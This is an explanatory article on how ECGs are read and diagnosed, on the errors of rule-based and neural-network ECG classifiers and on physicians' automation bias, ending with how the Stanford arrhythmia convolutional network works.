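# Deep-learning ECG classifiers and clinical diagnosis

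## What an ECG records and how a clinician gets from tracing to diagnosis

An electrocardiogram (ECG) uses electrodes on the skin to record the voltage changes the heart produces with each beat. Willem Einthoven's string galvanometer made precise recordings possible in 1903. In *Recommendations for the standardization and interpretation of the electrocardiogram part I*, Kligfield, Gettes and colleagues (2007) called the ECG the most common diagnostic procedure in heart medicine. It is painless and cheap, and the usual recording lasts ten seconds. Clinicians order one when a patient has chest pain, palpitations or a fainting episode, or to watch for the side effects of certain drugs.

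Computers have interpreted ECGs for decades by applying rules that people wrote. More recently, researchers have trained neural networks on large archives of recordings. Training adjusts a network's internal numbers until its output matches a set of known answers, and on several defined tasks these networks now equal or beat cardiologists. They are classifiers, which assign a recording to one or more fixed categories, usually with a score. A diagnosis is a judgement about which cause best explains a patient's findings, symptoms and other test results, and it guides treatment. How much of the diagnostic work a classifier does depends on what clinicians do with a tracing, which in turn depends on where the tracing comes from.

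### How a heartbeat becomes a tracing

A resting muscle cell in the ventricles, the heart's two lower chambers, which pump blood to the lungs and the body, has a voltage of about −90 millivolts across its membrane. When an electrical impulse arrives, positively charged ions rush in and raise the voltage to about +30 millivolts within 3 to 5 milliseconds (ms). This change, called depolarisation, triggers contraction. The voltage then stays on a plateau for roughly 175 ms while calcium enters. It returns to its resting level over another 75 ms or so as potassium flows out, a process called repolarisation.

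The impulse begins in the heart's pacemaker, the sinoatrial node, a clump of cells in the wall of the right atrium (one of the two upper chambers). According to the OpenStax anatomy textbook section *19.2 Cardiac Muscle and Electrical Activity*, the impulse takes about 50 ms to reach the atrioventricular node, the only normal electrical passage to the ventricles. It takes about 100 ms to pass through this node, while the atria finish emptying. It then runs down two bundle branches in about 25 ms, and fast-conducting fibres carry it through the ventricular muscle in about 75 ms more.

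On an ECG, depolarisation of the atria produces a small bump called the P wave. Depolarisation of the ventricles produces the tall, narrow QRS complex, which is larger because the ventricles contain far more muscle. The ventricles then repolarise, producing the T wave. The atria repolarise during the QRS complex, which hides their signal.

Skin electrodes pick up only part of the heart's electrical activity. Kligfield and colleagues explain that different regions of the heart generate electrical forces in different directions at the same time, and that the voltage at the skin reflects the forces that don't cancel out, weakened and altered by the tissues of the chest. A single measurement would miss much of this activity, so a standard recording uses ten electrodes, four on the limbs and six on the chest, to produce twelve leads. Each lead measures the voltage difference between two points,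 or between one point and an average of several. The line goes up when depolarisation travels towards a lead's positive end and down when it travels away, so the same beat has a different shape in each lead.

Clinicians locate a problem by comparing leads. Leads II, III and aVF face the lower surface of the heart, while V1 to V6 run across the front of the chest and round to the left side. No standard lead faces the back wall of the heart, so *Precision Medicine for Electrocardiogram Interpretation* (Namjouyan, Sejdić and colleagues, 2025) advises placing extra electrodes on the patient's back when a clinician suspects a heart attack in that wall.

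An ECG does not directly measure how well the heart pumps. A patient with no pulse can still have an orderly tracing. To see how well the muscle squeezes or whether a valve leaks, clinicians use an echocardiogram, an ultrasound scan of the beating heart.

### From tracing to decision

A careful reader first checks that the recording belongs to this patient, that the calibration is right, and that movement or electrical interference has not distorted it. Faults in the recording can look like disease. Kligfield and colleagues warn that a filter setting once common on rhythm monitors can shift the ST segment, the stretch between the QRS complex and the T wave where clinicians look for signs of a blocked artery. Electrodes can also be misplaced. Mason, Hancock and Gettes (2007), in *Recommendations for the standardization and interpretation of the electrocardiogram part II*, set out an official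 vocabulary for ECG reports that has separate codes for swapped limb electrodes and misplaced chest electrodes. Under their rules, a reader who notes that the QRS complex changes abnormally from V1 to V6 may attribute this to lung disease or to chest electrodes placed too high.

The reader then describes the tracing, in an order that Namjouyan and colleagues lay out. The reader works out the rate from the spacing of the beats, and judges the rhythm by whether a P wave precedes every QRS complex at a steady interval. The next steps are to assess the axis, which is the average direction of ventricular depolarisation, and to measure the intervals. The time from the start of the P wave to the start of the QRS complex is normally 120 to 200 ms, and the QRS complex itself normally lasts no more than 120 ms. Finally, the reader describes the shapes of the ST segment and the T wave. The result is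 a list of findings, which are features of the tracing that can each have several causes.

Clinicians use physiology to narrow the possible causes. A long gap between the P wave and the QRS complex points to slow conduction between the atria and ventricles. A wide QRS complex suggests a blocked bundle branch, which forces the impulse to spread slowly through ordinary muscle to reach one of the ventricles. Earlier tracings narrow the causes further, since an unusual T wave that has looked the same for ten years suggests different causes from one that appeared this morning. Mason and colleagues define six kinds of comparison statement for this purpose, including one for cases where the waveform has not changed but the two readings disagree.

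The clinician then weighs the ECG findings against information from outside the recording: the patient's symptoms and their timing, medications, examination results and blood tests. The clinician settles on the most likely cause, or the most dangerous one that remains possible, and decides what to do.

Mason and colleagues' vocabulary separates ECG findings from their possible causes. It contains 117 primary statements, such as "Prolonged QT interval", and a shorter list of secondary statements, introduced by "suggests" or "consider", that name possible causes. An ECG reader may not use a secondary statement without a primary one. Many primary statements, however, already name a disorder. Atrial fibrillation, for example, is a disorganised rhythm of the heart's upper chambers, an electrical condition for which the ECG is the best test. Even then, the ECG does not establish why the patient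 has it or whether it accounts for the symptoms.

### One finding, several causes: the long QT interval

The QT interval runs from the start of the QRS complex to the end of the T wave, covering the depolarisation and recovery of the ventricles. It shortens as the heart speeds up, so clinicians correct it to a rate of 60 beats a minute and call the result QTc. Bazett's formula divides the QT interval by the square root of the time between beats in seconds, and Fridericia's divides it by the cube root. *QT interval prolongation* (Gotta and Donner, 2025) gives the normal range for women as under 450 ms and the prolonged range as over 460 ms; for men, the limits are 430 and 450 ms. At 90 beats a minute, the beats are 0.667 seconds apart, and a woman's measured QT of 384 ms becomes 470 ms with Bazett's formula, which is prolonged, but 440 ms with Fridericia's, which is normal. The interval also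 varies by an average of 24 ms over the day and is longest at about three in the morning.

Suppose a woman who has fainted has a heart rate of 60, at which the two formulas agree, and a QTc of 470 ms. This QTc means her ventricles are slow to recover. Cells that are still recovering can fire again too early. Because neighbouring regions recover at different speeds, the stray impulse can circle through the muscle and set off torsades de pointes, a fast ventricular rhythm that can kill. Recovery depends mostly on potassium leaving the cells, and several quite different things can slow it.

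Drugs are a frequent cause of a long QT interval. Many of them block the hERG channel, a pore through which much of the potassium leaves heart cells. CredibleMeds, a database widely used by clinicians, grades more than 220 drugs by risk. The risky groups include certain antibiotics, antipsychotics and drugs for abnormal heart rhythms. Clinicians stop or replace the drug and monitor the ECG until the interval returns to normal.

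Low potassium in the blood has much the same effect because, as *Torsade de Pointes Induced by Hypokalemia from Imipenem and Piperacillin* explains, it reduces the number of potassium channels. Here the treatment is potassium, which Gotta and Donner would keep in the upper part of the normal range, with magnesium if that is low too. Low potassium also tends to flatten the T wave and bring out the U wave, a small bump after it, which may help a clinician recognize the cause from the tracing. But these signs are weak enough evidence that Mason and colleagues give low potassium and drug effects a single code.

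Congenital long QT syndrome, an inherited disorder of the ion channels, affects roughly one newborn in 2,000 to 2,500. In the two most common forms a potassium channel works poorly, and in the third a sodium channel lets in too much current. Gotta and Donner recommend the beta-blockers nadolol or propranolol for the potassium forms and mexiletine, a sodium-channel blocker, for the sodium form. Patients whose dangerous rhythms persist despite medication need an implanted defibrillator. The triggers also differ by gene, with strenuous exercise or a jump into cold water in one form, a sudden alarm clock in another, and rest and sleep in the third. Relatives may carry the same variant, so the diagnosis matters for them too.

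Ischaemia, a shortage of blood to the heart muscle, explains a long QT interval less well. It disturbs repolarisation and can lengthen the QT, but Mason and colleagues link it to changes in the ST segment and T wave rather than to a long QT, and Gotta and Donner mention a heart attack only as a risk factor for torsades. Still, if the woman also has chest pain and newly inverted T waves, the urgent possibility is a narrowed or blocked coronary artery, which is treated by restoring blood flow.

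Based on this list, the clinician asks what she was doing when she fainted, whether a young relative has died suddenly, which medicines she has started lately, what her potassium, magnesium and calcium levels are, and whether the QT interval was normal on last year's ECG. Gotta and Donner report that acquired QT prolongation occurs in more than 20% of hospital patients, so if she is in hospital, a drug or a blood abnormality is a much better first guess than a rare genetic cause. Some decisions cannot wait for the answers, and it is sensible to stop a suspect drug and keep her on a monitor on the first afternoon.

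The diagnostic score for the inherited syndrome shows how the same tracing can lead to different conclusions depending on the patient's history. Diagnosis requires more than 3 points, and her QTc of 470 ms earns 2. Fainting during physical or emotional stress would add 2 more, which is enough to establish the diagnosis. Fainting without stress would add only 1, and a total of 3 is not enough without further evidence, such as a family member with the syndrome. With no history at all, she would stay at 2.

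A long QT can also have more than one cause. *Unmasking Long QT Syndrome in the Emergency Department* notes that inherited long QT syndrome can be invisible on the ECG until a drug or an electrolyte problem exposes it. A clinician who stops the drug, sees the interval shorten and looks no further may miss why the drug affected that patient so strongly. A long QT also does not prove that the heart caused the faint. *A Case Report on QTc Prolongation* describes a patient with an extreme QTc of 692 ms, whose clinicians still used the history and physical examination to look for other causes, such as a fall in blood pressure on standing.

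### What a classifier does

For this woman, a classifier could supply the phrase "prolonged QT interval" quickly and perhaps more consistently than a tired doctor. *Advances in the Interpretation of the Electrocardiogram by Artificial Intelligence* (Lobodzinski and Piotrowicz, 2026) describes a classifier's usual input as the standard ten-second, twelve-lead recording. At 250 samples a second, that is 12 × 10 × 250, or 30,000 numbers. The network passes them through layers of arithmetic and produces one score for each category on a list that its developers fixed before training. A threshold turns each score into a flag. The input doesn't include her medication list, her potassium level or her cousin's death, except to the extent that the waveform reflects them.

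Most ECG networks learn from labelled examples, so what they learn depends on the categories and on where the correct answers came from. Researchers call the source of the answers the reference standard. *The emerging role of artificial intelligence enabled electrocardiograms in healthcare* (Sau and Ng, 2023) gives two examples of labels. A cardiologist can recognise left bundle branch block from the tracing, but diagnosing left ventricular dysfunction, a weakness of the heart's main pumping chamber, requires another test, normally an echocardiogram.

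When the label is visible in the tracing, people supply the reference standard. Developers often extract these labels in bulk from diagnostic reports in hospital archives, and they may convene a panel of cardiologists to label the test set. Human readers disagree with one another, and with themselves on a second reading. A claim that a network outperformed cardiologists at naming rhythms therefore means that it agreed with the panel more often than a cardiologist working alone did. This is a real achievement, because clinicians do this task every day, but the panel's accuracy limits what the comparison can show. If the whole panel makes the same mistake, that mistake counts as the right answer, and a network that avoids it is scored as wrong.

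When the label comes from an ultrasound scan, a genetic test or later events, a network can in principle outperform every human reader, because the label does not depend on anyone's reading of the ECG. But outperforming cardiologists is a weaker result here than it sounds, because they do not normally judge pumping strength from an ECG. If they suspect a weak heart, they order the scan. A network that outperforms them shows that the waveform contains information trained readers do not extract, which is scientifically striking. For patients, the more useful comparison is whether the network finds people missed by ordinary care, in which the clinician has the history, the examination and the option of a scan.

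A reader can check the label "prolonged QT interval" by measuring the tracing with a ruler, but some people with inherited long QT syndrome have a mostly normal QTc (the QT interval corrected for heart rate). Gotta and Donner point to work in which AI may detect the syndrome in these people from subtle features such as the shape of the T wave. Training or testing a network to do this requires knowing who has the syndrome, which can't be determined from the QT measurement alone.

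A classifier trained on labels from another test comes closer to naming a disease, but its output can still fall short of a diagnosis. Sau and Ng give the example of aortic stenosis, a narrowing of the valve through which blood leaves the heart. A network may correctly flag it in a patient whose breathlessness has another cause, and a clinician who stops there would mistake an incidental finding for the explanation for the symptom.

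### Measures of accuracy

Sensitivity is the share of people with a condition whom a test flags, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the test clears. The probability that a flagged patient has the condition is a different measure, the positive predictive value, which depends heavily on how common the condition is among the people tested.

Suppose a clinic uses a classifier with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity on 1,000 people, 10 of whom have the condition. It flags 9 of the 10 people with the condition and 99 of the 990 people without it. Of the 108 people flagged, 9 have the condition, so the positive predictive value is about 8%. If half of the 1,000 people had the condition, the same classifier would flag 450 of the 500 people with it and 50 of the 500 without it, and the positive predictive value would be 450 out of 500, or 90%.

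| Share of 1,000 people with the condition | Correct flags | False flags | Positive predictive value | Share of cleared people who have the condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 | 99 | 8% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 90 | 90 | 50% | 1.2% |
| 50% | 450 | 50 | 90% | 10% |

The last column matters as much as the one before it. Among people at high risk, one in ten of those who test negative still has the disease. Few clinicians would send home a patient with a suspected heart attack if the chance of one were still 10%.

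The rarer the disease, the larger the share of positive results that are false. Sau and Ng cite a network that detects hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, an inherited thickening of the heart muscle, with 87% sensitivity and 90% specificity. If one person in 500 has the disease, screening 100,000 people would flag 174 of the 200 who have it and 9,980 who do not. Fewer than 2% of those flagged would have the disease, and the rest would face an unnecessary scan and some worry. Sau and Ng consider screening easier to justify for a weak left ventricle, which is fairly common and has very effective treatments, than for rare diseases without established treatments.

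Pretest probability is how likely a patient is to have a condition before the test result is known, given their symptoms, age and history. It plays the same role for one patient that prevalence plays for a population. A flag from the 90/90 classifier multiplies the odds of having the condition by 9, because it flags 90% of people who have the condition and 10% of people who don't. Odds of 1 to 99 become 9 to 99, and even odds become 9 to 1. The clinician has to supply the starting odds, and asks about fainting, relatives and medicines largely to estimate them.

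Studies of ECG networks usually report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) first. It is the chance that the classifier scores a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The network for hypertrophic cardiomyopathy reached 0.96. The AUROC summarizes performance over all possible thresholds, which makes it useful for comparing models, but a clinic has to choose one threshold and accept the errors it produces. The AUROC also depends on who the patients without the condition are, because a diseased heart is easier to tell from a healthy volunteer's than from that of another patient on the same ward.

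The AUROC also does not measure calibration, which is how closely predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, about 20 of every 100 people with a score of 20% have the condition. Halving all of that model's scores would make its probabilities badly wrong but leave its AUROC unchanged, because the patients would stay in the same order. A model that is well calibrated in a cardiology clinic where one patient in five has a weak heart will tend to overstate the risk in a general practice where one in a hundred does, even if it ranks the patients just as well.

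## Automated ECG reports at Cedars-Sinai and what physicians change in them

Most ECG machines print an interpretation along with the tracing. The first attempt to have a computer interpret an ECG dates from 1960, according to a Japanese task force's *Expert consensus document on automated diagnosis of the electrocardiogram* (2021). Many hospitals still use programs that work on the same principle as those from the early decades. Clinicians see these readings every day, so any neural network that enters a hospital has to improve on them.

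### How a rule-based program works

The program first converts the voltage in each lead to numbers, finds the QRS complexes and combines similar beats into one representative beat to reduce noise. It then marks where each wave begins and ends, and uses these marks to calculate the heart rate, intervals, axis and the height or depth of each wave.

Next, the program compares the measurements with limits that people have written into it. If a woman's QTc is above the limit, the program selects the statement "prolonged QT interval". If the beats are irregular and it finds no consistent P waves, it selects "atrial fibrillation". A typical rule for an old heart attack in the lower wall requires a Q wave, a downward dip at the start of the QRS complex, that lasts at least 30 ms and is at least 0.1 mV deep in two of the three leads II, III and aVF. The dip appears because dead muscle produces no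 electrical force, so at the start of the beat these leads record only the forces that travel away from them. The program prints every statement whose conditions the measurements meet.

People choose the features and set the limits in this method, unlike in deep learning, where a network learns its own features from the voltages. An engineer can trace a printed statement back to the measurement that triggered it.

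Because the limits are fixed, small measurement errors can change the output. The end of the T wave is often a gentle slope, and two careful readers may place it differently. The woman with a QTc of 470 ms by Bazett's formula at 90 beats a minute would have a QTc of 452 ms if the program placed the end of her T wave 15 ms earlier, and the report would omit the statement. That difference is less than half the width of the smallest square on standard ECG paper.

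The program also has almost no information about the patient. *The Role of an ECG Interpretation Algorithm*, from the leading manufacturer GE HealthCare, acknowledges that such algorithms cannot take in the full clinical context and that a human reader has to check and correct their output.

### What physicians changed

In *Factors associated with physician modifications to automated ECG interpretations*, Chiu, Sahashi and colleagues (2025) compared automated reports with the versions physicians finalised for 159,630 ECGs recorded between 2011 and 2023 at Cedars-Sinai Medical Center, an academic hospital in Los Angeles. The automated reports came from GE's Marquette 12SL, a rule-based program. The researchers counted any difference in the text as a modification. Physicians had modified 49,889 reports, or 31.3%.

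The hospital recorded 769,088 resting ECGs in those years. The researchers left out of their sample any that no physician had reviewed, along with those read by physicians who changed more than 95% of their reports. Because a few people read most of the hospital's ECGs, the researchers included only 10,000 randomly chosen ECGs from each of the eight busiest readers, who still account for half of the sample. The rate for the hospital as a whole could therefore be higher or lower than 31.3%.

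The modification rate was 42.2% in 2011–12 and 18.4% in 2023, but it did not fall steadily.

| Period | ECGs in the sample | Reports modified | Most common program version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011–12 | 49,185 | 42.2% | 20 (62% of ECGs) |
| 2013–14 | 13,110 | 30.9% | 22 (44%) |
| 2015–16 | 9,600 | 47.6% | 22 (88%) |
| 2017–18 | 10,838 | 39.4% | 22 (72%) |
| 2019–20 | 11,973 | 21.7% | 22 (65%) |
| 2021–22 | 23,343 | 25.6% | 23 (51%) |
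| 2023 | 41,572 | 18.4% | 23 (98%) |

Better software, the explanation Chiu and colleagues suggest, may account for part of the decline. But version 22 was the most common version both in 2015–16, when physicians modified nearly half of the reports, and in 2019–20, when they modified about a fifth. Something else must also have changed, perhaps the mix of physicians or their habits. The researchers could not account for staff turnover or changes in hospital practice.

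The researchers tracked physicians' changes to 69 terms. Physicians most often added "prolonged QT interval" (2,565 reports), followed by "electronic ventricular pacemaker" (1,826) and "sinus rhythm", the heart's normal rhythm (1,619). They most often deleted "inferior infarct", a heart attack in the lower wall (1,925 reports), followed by "anterior infarct", one in the front wall (1,371), and "sinus rhythm" (1,245).

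To explain the long QT pattern, Chiu and colleagues suggest that the program may use too conservative a limit, mismeasure the interval, or suppress the statement when the tracing has other abnormalities. A pacemaker's pulse lasts about half a millisecond and can be tiny at the skin, so a program may miss it, but a physician can learn about the pacemaker from the patient's chart.

The infarct deletions are consistent with a program that reports infarcts too readily. Across the 14 terms related to ischaemia, physicians made 7,290 deletions and 869 additions. A small Q wave in lead III can be normal, and chest electrodes placed too high can produce a pattern that looks like an old heart attack in the front wall. A physician who has a recent echocardiogram showing that every wall moves well has good reason to delete the infarct statement.

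Chiu and colleagues report that physicians removed "inferior infarct" from 32.0% of the automated reports that contained it and "anterior infarct" from 44.6%, but these percentages cover only the reports that physicians modified. For "sinus rhythm", for example, the 25,363 reports with the term and the 24,526 without it add up to exactly 49,889, the number of modified reports. The percentages exclude infarct statements in the other 109,741 reports, which physicians left unchanged, so the real deletion rates are almost certainly lower. Similarly, physicians added "prolonged QT interval" to 5.6% of the modified reports that lacked it, but to only 1.6% of the whole sample.

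Physicians with less than 15 years' experience modified 24.7% of reports, those with 16 to 23 years modified 41.5%, and those with more than 36 years modified 28.4%. The rate rises and then falls, although Chiu and colleagues describe a rising trend and suggest that physicians may scrutinize reports more closely, or overrule the program more confidently, as they gain experience. Half of the sample came from eight people, so the habits of one or two busy readers could produce this peak.

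A modification does not prove that the program was wrong. Physicians typed their changes as free text, and rewording a statement without changing its meaning counted as a modification just as removing a false heart attack did. Nobody re-read the tracings to decide whether the program or the physician was right, and the researchers had no data on patients' later outcomes. An unmodified report does not prove that the physician agreed with it either, because a busy physician may let a doubtful statement stand or not look closely enough to doubt it. The 18.4% modification rate in 2023 could mean that the program had improved, that physicians were checking less, or both.

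A study that did re-read the tracings found more errors. *The most common errors in automatic ECG interpretation* (2025) compared automatic readings with a fresh analysis of ECGs from 526 patients and found about 39% of the readings wrong. Of the wrong readings, 58% missed something and 57% reported something that was not there, with some doing both. The patients differed from those at Cedars-Sinai, so the two rates are not directly comparable, but the result is a reason to doubt that every unmodified report is correct.

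### How accurate human readers are

Physicians' corrections are limited by how accurately the physicians themselves read ECGs. The best pooled estimates of that accuracy come from a systematic review of 78 studies with more than 10,000 participants, published in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in 2020. NEJM's summary of the review gives an accuracy of 42% for medical students, 56% for residents (doctors in specialist training), 69% for practising physicians and 75% for cardiologists and cardiology trainees. *Impact of automatic acquisition of key clinical information* (2023) reports that accuracy in individual studies ranged from 4% to 95%.

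Many of these scores come from tests in which an organiser chose the tracings and the reader knew little or nothing about the patient, so they do not mean that a cardiologist gets one patient in four wrong. *Assessment of real-time electrocardiogram effects on interpretation quality by emergency physicians* (2023) comes closer to practice. Senior emergency physicians read 905 ECGs as the patients came in, cardiologists then read the same tracings, and an expert settled the disagreements. The emergency physicians' readings matched the final readings in 78% of cases overall and 66% for major abnormalities. They sorted 82% of the ECGs correctly by urgency, which is arguably what matters most in an emergency department.

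In *Predictors of ECG Interpretation Proficiency in Healthcare Professionals*, 1,206 doctors, students, nurses and other staff averaged 56.4% on an ECG interpretation test. Scores rose with the number of ECGs a person read each week but showed no significant association with years of clinical experience.

Claims that a network beats physicians depend heavily on this baseline. A network that scores 80% on a test looks superhuman next to residents who score 56%, but only slightly better than cardiologists who score 75%. The human score drops further if the test contains many findings that people read badly, such as a long QT. *Impact of automatic acquisition of key clinical information* cites research in which most doctors, including many cardiologists, could not correctly identify a long QT. Physicians at Cedars-Sinai added this term more often than any other, so some of their additions may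 be mistakes.

### How a wrong reading sways the reader

In *Impact of Computer-Interpreted ECGs on the Accuracy of Healthcare Professionals* (2023), Kashou, Noseworthy and colleagues had 892 doctors, students, nurses and other staff read 30 ECGs with a short clinical statement, then read the same 30 in a new order with the computer's report attached. On average, accuracy rose by 15.1 percentage points and reading time fell by 52 seconds per ECG. Medical students gained the most accuracy, 19.9 points, but even cardiology trainees gained 10.9. Since everyone saw the same tracings twice, some of the gain may come from practice.

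An average gain can hide harm in the cases where the computer is wrong. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. In a 2017 experiment on this bias in ECG reading, *The Role of Computerized Diagnostic Proposals*, Novotny, Bond and colleagues recruited 15 cardiology trainees and 15 trainees from other branches of internal medicine at a Czech university hospital. Each trainee read the same 100 ECGs three times, at four-week intervals, for 9,000 readings in all. In one round the ECGs had no suggested diagnosis. In another, each had one suggestion, and the researchers had deliberately made half of the suggestions wrong. In the last round, each had four suggestions, one of them correct.

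Both groups accepted a correct single suggestion almost nine times in ten. Cardiology trainees still accepted a wrong one 30.7% of the time and the others 42.3%, although this difference was not statistically significant. Both groups did worse with a wrong suggestion than with none. A correct suggestion eliminated the difference in performance between the groups, so less skilled readers could benefit most from the computer's help and were probably also most at risk from its errors.

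The trainees' confidence ratings barely tracked their accuracy and were a poor guide to who had been misled. Four suggestions worked better than none, and Novotny and colleagues argue that a list makes readers weigh alternatives and stops them from anchoring on the first answer. That may be right, but the test design favoured the list, because the correct answer was always on it and the four-suggestion round always came last, when the trainees had already read every tracing twice.

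The experiment also differed from practice in ways that could bias the result in either direction. The trainees did not have the patients' histories, which might have helped them spot wrong suggestions. But half of the suggestions were wrong, far more than most clinicians would see at work, and such frequent errors give readers reason to be suspicious. Users may be less careful with a program that is right nine times in ten.

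Novotny and colleagues summarise two older, smaller experiments with similar results. In one, wrong computer advice significantly influenced 30 residents reading 23 ECGs. In the other, 110 residents judged a single ECG with a short case description, and an incorrect computer reading changed how aggressively they chose to treat the patient.

Neural networks are more accurate than the old programs, so physicians may trust them more. In *Tell Me or Show Me*, Grundgeiger, Kutter and colleagues (2025) told 23 physicians at a German university hospital that a very good but imperfect algorithm was helping them with nine ECGs. The researchers had actually prepared the advice themselves, and all of it was correct. The physicians scored 56% without help, 66% when the relevant stretches of the tracing were highlighted, and 80% when they saw a written diagnosis. Only the difference between the written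 diagnosis and no help was statistically significant.

Physicians scored 80% with the advice, although copying it would have scored 100%. Physicians can trust a machine too little as well as too much. The study did not test wrong advice. Highlighting made physicians look longer at the right part of the tracing but did not make them significantly more accurate, and many found the marks distracting. Cardiologists who saw the score of EchoNext, a network that looks for structural heart disease, also improved but still did worse than the network.

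In a study of 44 cardiology residents and specialists reading ECGs with AI support, Cabitza (2023) discusses the risk that explanations of a network's output cause new errors.

The 2026 evidence on how readers respond to wrong advice from newer systems comes mainly from outside ECG reading. *AI assistance for fetal ultrasound interpretation in a multi-reader study* (2026) found that a network greatly improved readers' performance, but that they followed it in 70% of cases when it missed an abnormality and in 76% when it raised a false alarm. Some readers would have made the same mistakes alone, so these figures overstate the network's influence.

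*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) avoids that problem by recording each physician's answer before they saw any advice. Help from a language model raised the accuracy of 46 physicians from 70.8% to 82.6%. When a physician had the right answer and the model offered a wrong one, the physician kept the right answer only 64.6% of the time. Physicians resisted wrong advice 92% of the time when it had no supporting citation and 35% of the time when it had one.

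Expertise offers some protection against wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion* (2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers.

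Cardiologists reading heart ultrasounds were less willing to accept AI advice. In *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis* (2026), none of the five consistently accepted the AI's recommendation, and their average AUROC rose only from 0.865 to 0.883, which was not statistically significant. Two of the five did improve significantly, and those who took more of the advice generally gained more. Physicians who distrust a good system lose most of its benefit, although trusting it too readily leads them to repeat its errors.

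### False atrial fibrillation and its treatment

Readers in these experiments lost a point for a wrong answer, but a wrong diagnosis of atrial fibrillation can harm a patient. When the atria no longer contract properly, blood can pool and clot in them, and a clot that travels to the brain causes a stroke. Doctors therefore give many patients with atrial fibrillation anticoagulants, drugs that make clots less likely but serious bleeding more likely. A patient who takes them because of a wrong diagnosis runs the risk of bleeding without the benefit.

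A rule-based program that looks for irregular beats without clear P waves can easily report atrial fibrillation that is not there. Extra beats make a normal rhythm irregular, and a trembling hand or a loose electrode can hide the P waves in noise.

Bogun, Anh and colleagues (2004), in *Misdiagnosis of atrial fibrillation and its clinical consequences*, re-read 2,298 ECGs, from 1,085 patients, that a computer had labelled as atrial fibrillation. According to the abstract, which Dr. Smith's ECG Blog reproduces, the label was wrong on 442 ECGs (19%) from 382 patients. For 92 of these patients (24%), the physician who had ordered the ECG did not correct the error. *Black Box Warning*, an article about language models in infectious-disease medicine, reports that 10% received unnecessary anticoagulants and drugs for abnormal rhythms.

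Fifteen years later, *Erroneous computer-based interpretations of atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter* (2019) found fewer false diagnoses in primary care in one Swedish region. The computer was wrong for 89 of the 988 patients it had labelled with atrial fibrillation or atrial flutter, a related rhythm in which an impulse circles through the atria. Its positive predictive value was 91%. Primary care physicians left 36 of the 89 errors uncorrected, and 12 patients received anticoagulants they should not have had.

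The Swedish physicians missed 40% of the computer's errors, compared with 24% in the other study, although the computer made fewer errors in Sweden. Automation bias could explain this, since a reader who has found the computer right nine times in ten has less reason to check it. But only one of the studies covered primary care, the programs differed, and 89 patients are too few to be sure.

Both studies started with ECGs that the computer had labelled as abnormal, so they did not cover patients whose atrial fibrillation it missed and who went without treatment that could have prevented a stroke. The Swedish study was also too small to show whether the drugs seriously harmed any of the 12 patients.

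## Neural networks that name heart rhythms: the Stanford classifier and DeepRhythmAI

Many abnormal rhythms come and go, and a ten-second tracing often misses them. Clinicians therefore send patients with palpitations or unexplained fainting home with an ambulatory monitor, a small device that records the heart's rhythm for days. The heart beats 80,000 to 100,000 times a day, so no physician reads the whole recording. Usually, a program marks suspect stretches, a trained technician reviews the recording and corrects the marks, and a physician receives a report of selected episodes.

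The older programs do their part of this work poorly. *Cardiologist-Level Arrhythmia Detection with Convolutional Neural Networks* (Rajpurkar, Hannun and colleagues, 2017) cites one study in which only about half of a program's labels for abnormal rhythms were correct, and another in which a program recognised just one in seven cases of second-degree atrioventricular block, in which some impulses from the atria fail to reach the ventricles. Rajpurkar and colleagues, at Stanford University, trained a neural network for the task instead. *Cardiologist-Level Arrhythmia Detection and Classification in Ambulatory Electrocardiograms* (Hannun, Rajpurkar and colleagues, 2019) describes a later version trained on more patients. The system is now old, but its design is simple enough to follow from start to finish.

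### From voltages to a rhythm label

The recordings came from the Zio monitor, a chest patch that samples a single lead 200 times a second. The network's only input is a 30-second strip, or 6,000 samples, without the patient's age, symptoms or medicines. For every 256 samples, or 1.28 seconds, it produces one of 12 labels: normal sinus rhythm, noise, or one of ten abnormal rhythms. The 23 labels for each strip show roughly when a rhythm starts and stops.

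The basic operation is convolution. A filter is a short row of numbers called weights. The network lines the filter up with the start of the signal, multiplies each voltage by the weight beside it and adds the products. It then moves the filter along and repeats this, producing a new row of numbers that measure how well each part of the signal matches the filter.

Take a filter with only three weights, −1, 2 and −1, and a QRS complex with the voltages 0, 1, 5, 10, 4, −2 and 0, in tenths of a millivolt. The filter gives these results:

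| Voltages under the filter | Calculation | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 5 | −0 + 2 − 5 | −3 |
| 1, 5, 10 | −1 + 10 − 10 | −1 |
| 5, 10, 4 | −5 + 20 − 4 | 11 |
| 10, 4, −2 | −10 + 8 + 2 | 0 |
| 4, −2, 0 | −4 − 4 − 0 | −8 |

The output is large only at the sharp peak, so the filter works as a crude spike detector. At the rounded top of a T wave, where neighbouring voltages might be 3, 4 and 4, it gives 1. The network then replaces negative outputs with zero, which leaves 0, 0, 11, 0, 0 around the sharp peak. Without this step, extra layers would add nothing, because any stack of filters would be equivalent to one long filter.

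Each filter in the Stanford network has 16 weights and so spans 80 ms, about the width of a QRS complex. The number of filters grows from 32 in the first layers to 256 in the last. The weights start as random numbers, and training adjusts them.

Later filters work on the outputs of earlier ones, and they cover more time because the network repeatedly halves the number of values in each row. After four halvings, neighbouring values are 16 samples apart, so a 16-weight filter spans about 1.3 seconds, longer than a resting heartbeat. After seven, it spans about ten seconds. An early filter might respond to peaks and a later one to uneven gaps between them, which are one sign of atrial fibrillation, though real filters rarely have such clear roles. The network halves the rows eight times in all, so it outputs one label for every 256 (2⁸) samples.

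A network this deep is hard to train because corrections must pass back from the last layer to the first. Hannun and colleagues grouped 32 of the 33 convolutional layers into 16 residual blocks of two layers each. A residual block adds its own input to whatever its layers compute. If the input is 11 and the layers compute −2, the block passes on 9. If the layers can't usefully change the input, they only need to produce zero, and the input goes through unchanged. This shortcut also gives corrections a direct route back to the early layers. Hannun and colleagues found that shortcuts helped once the network had more than eight layers.

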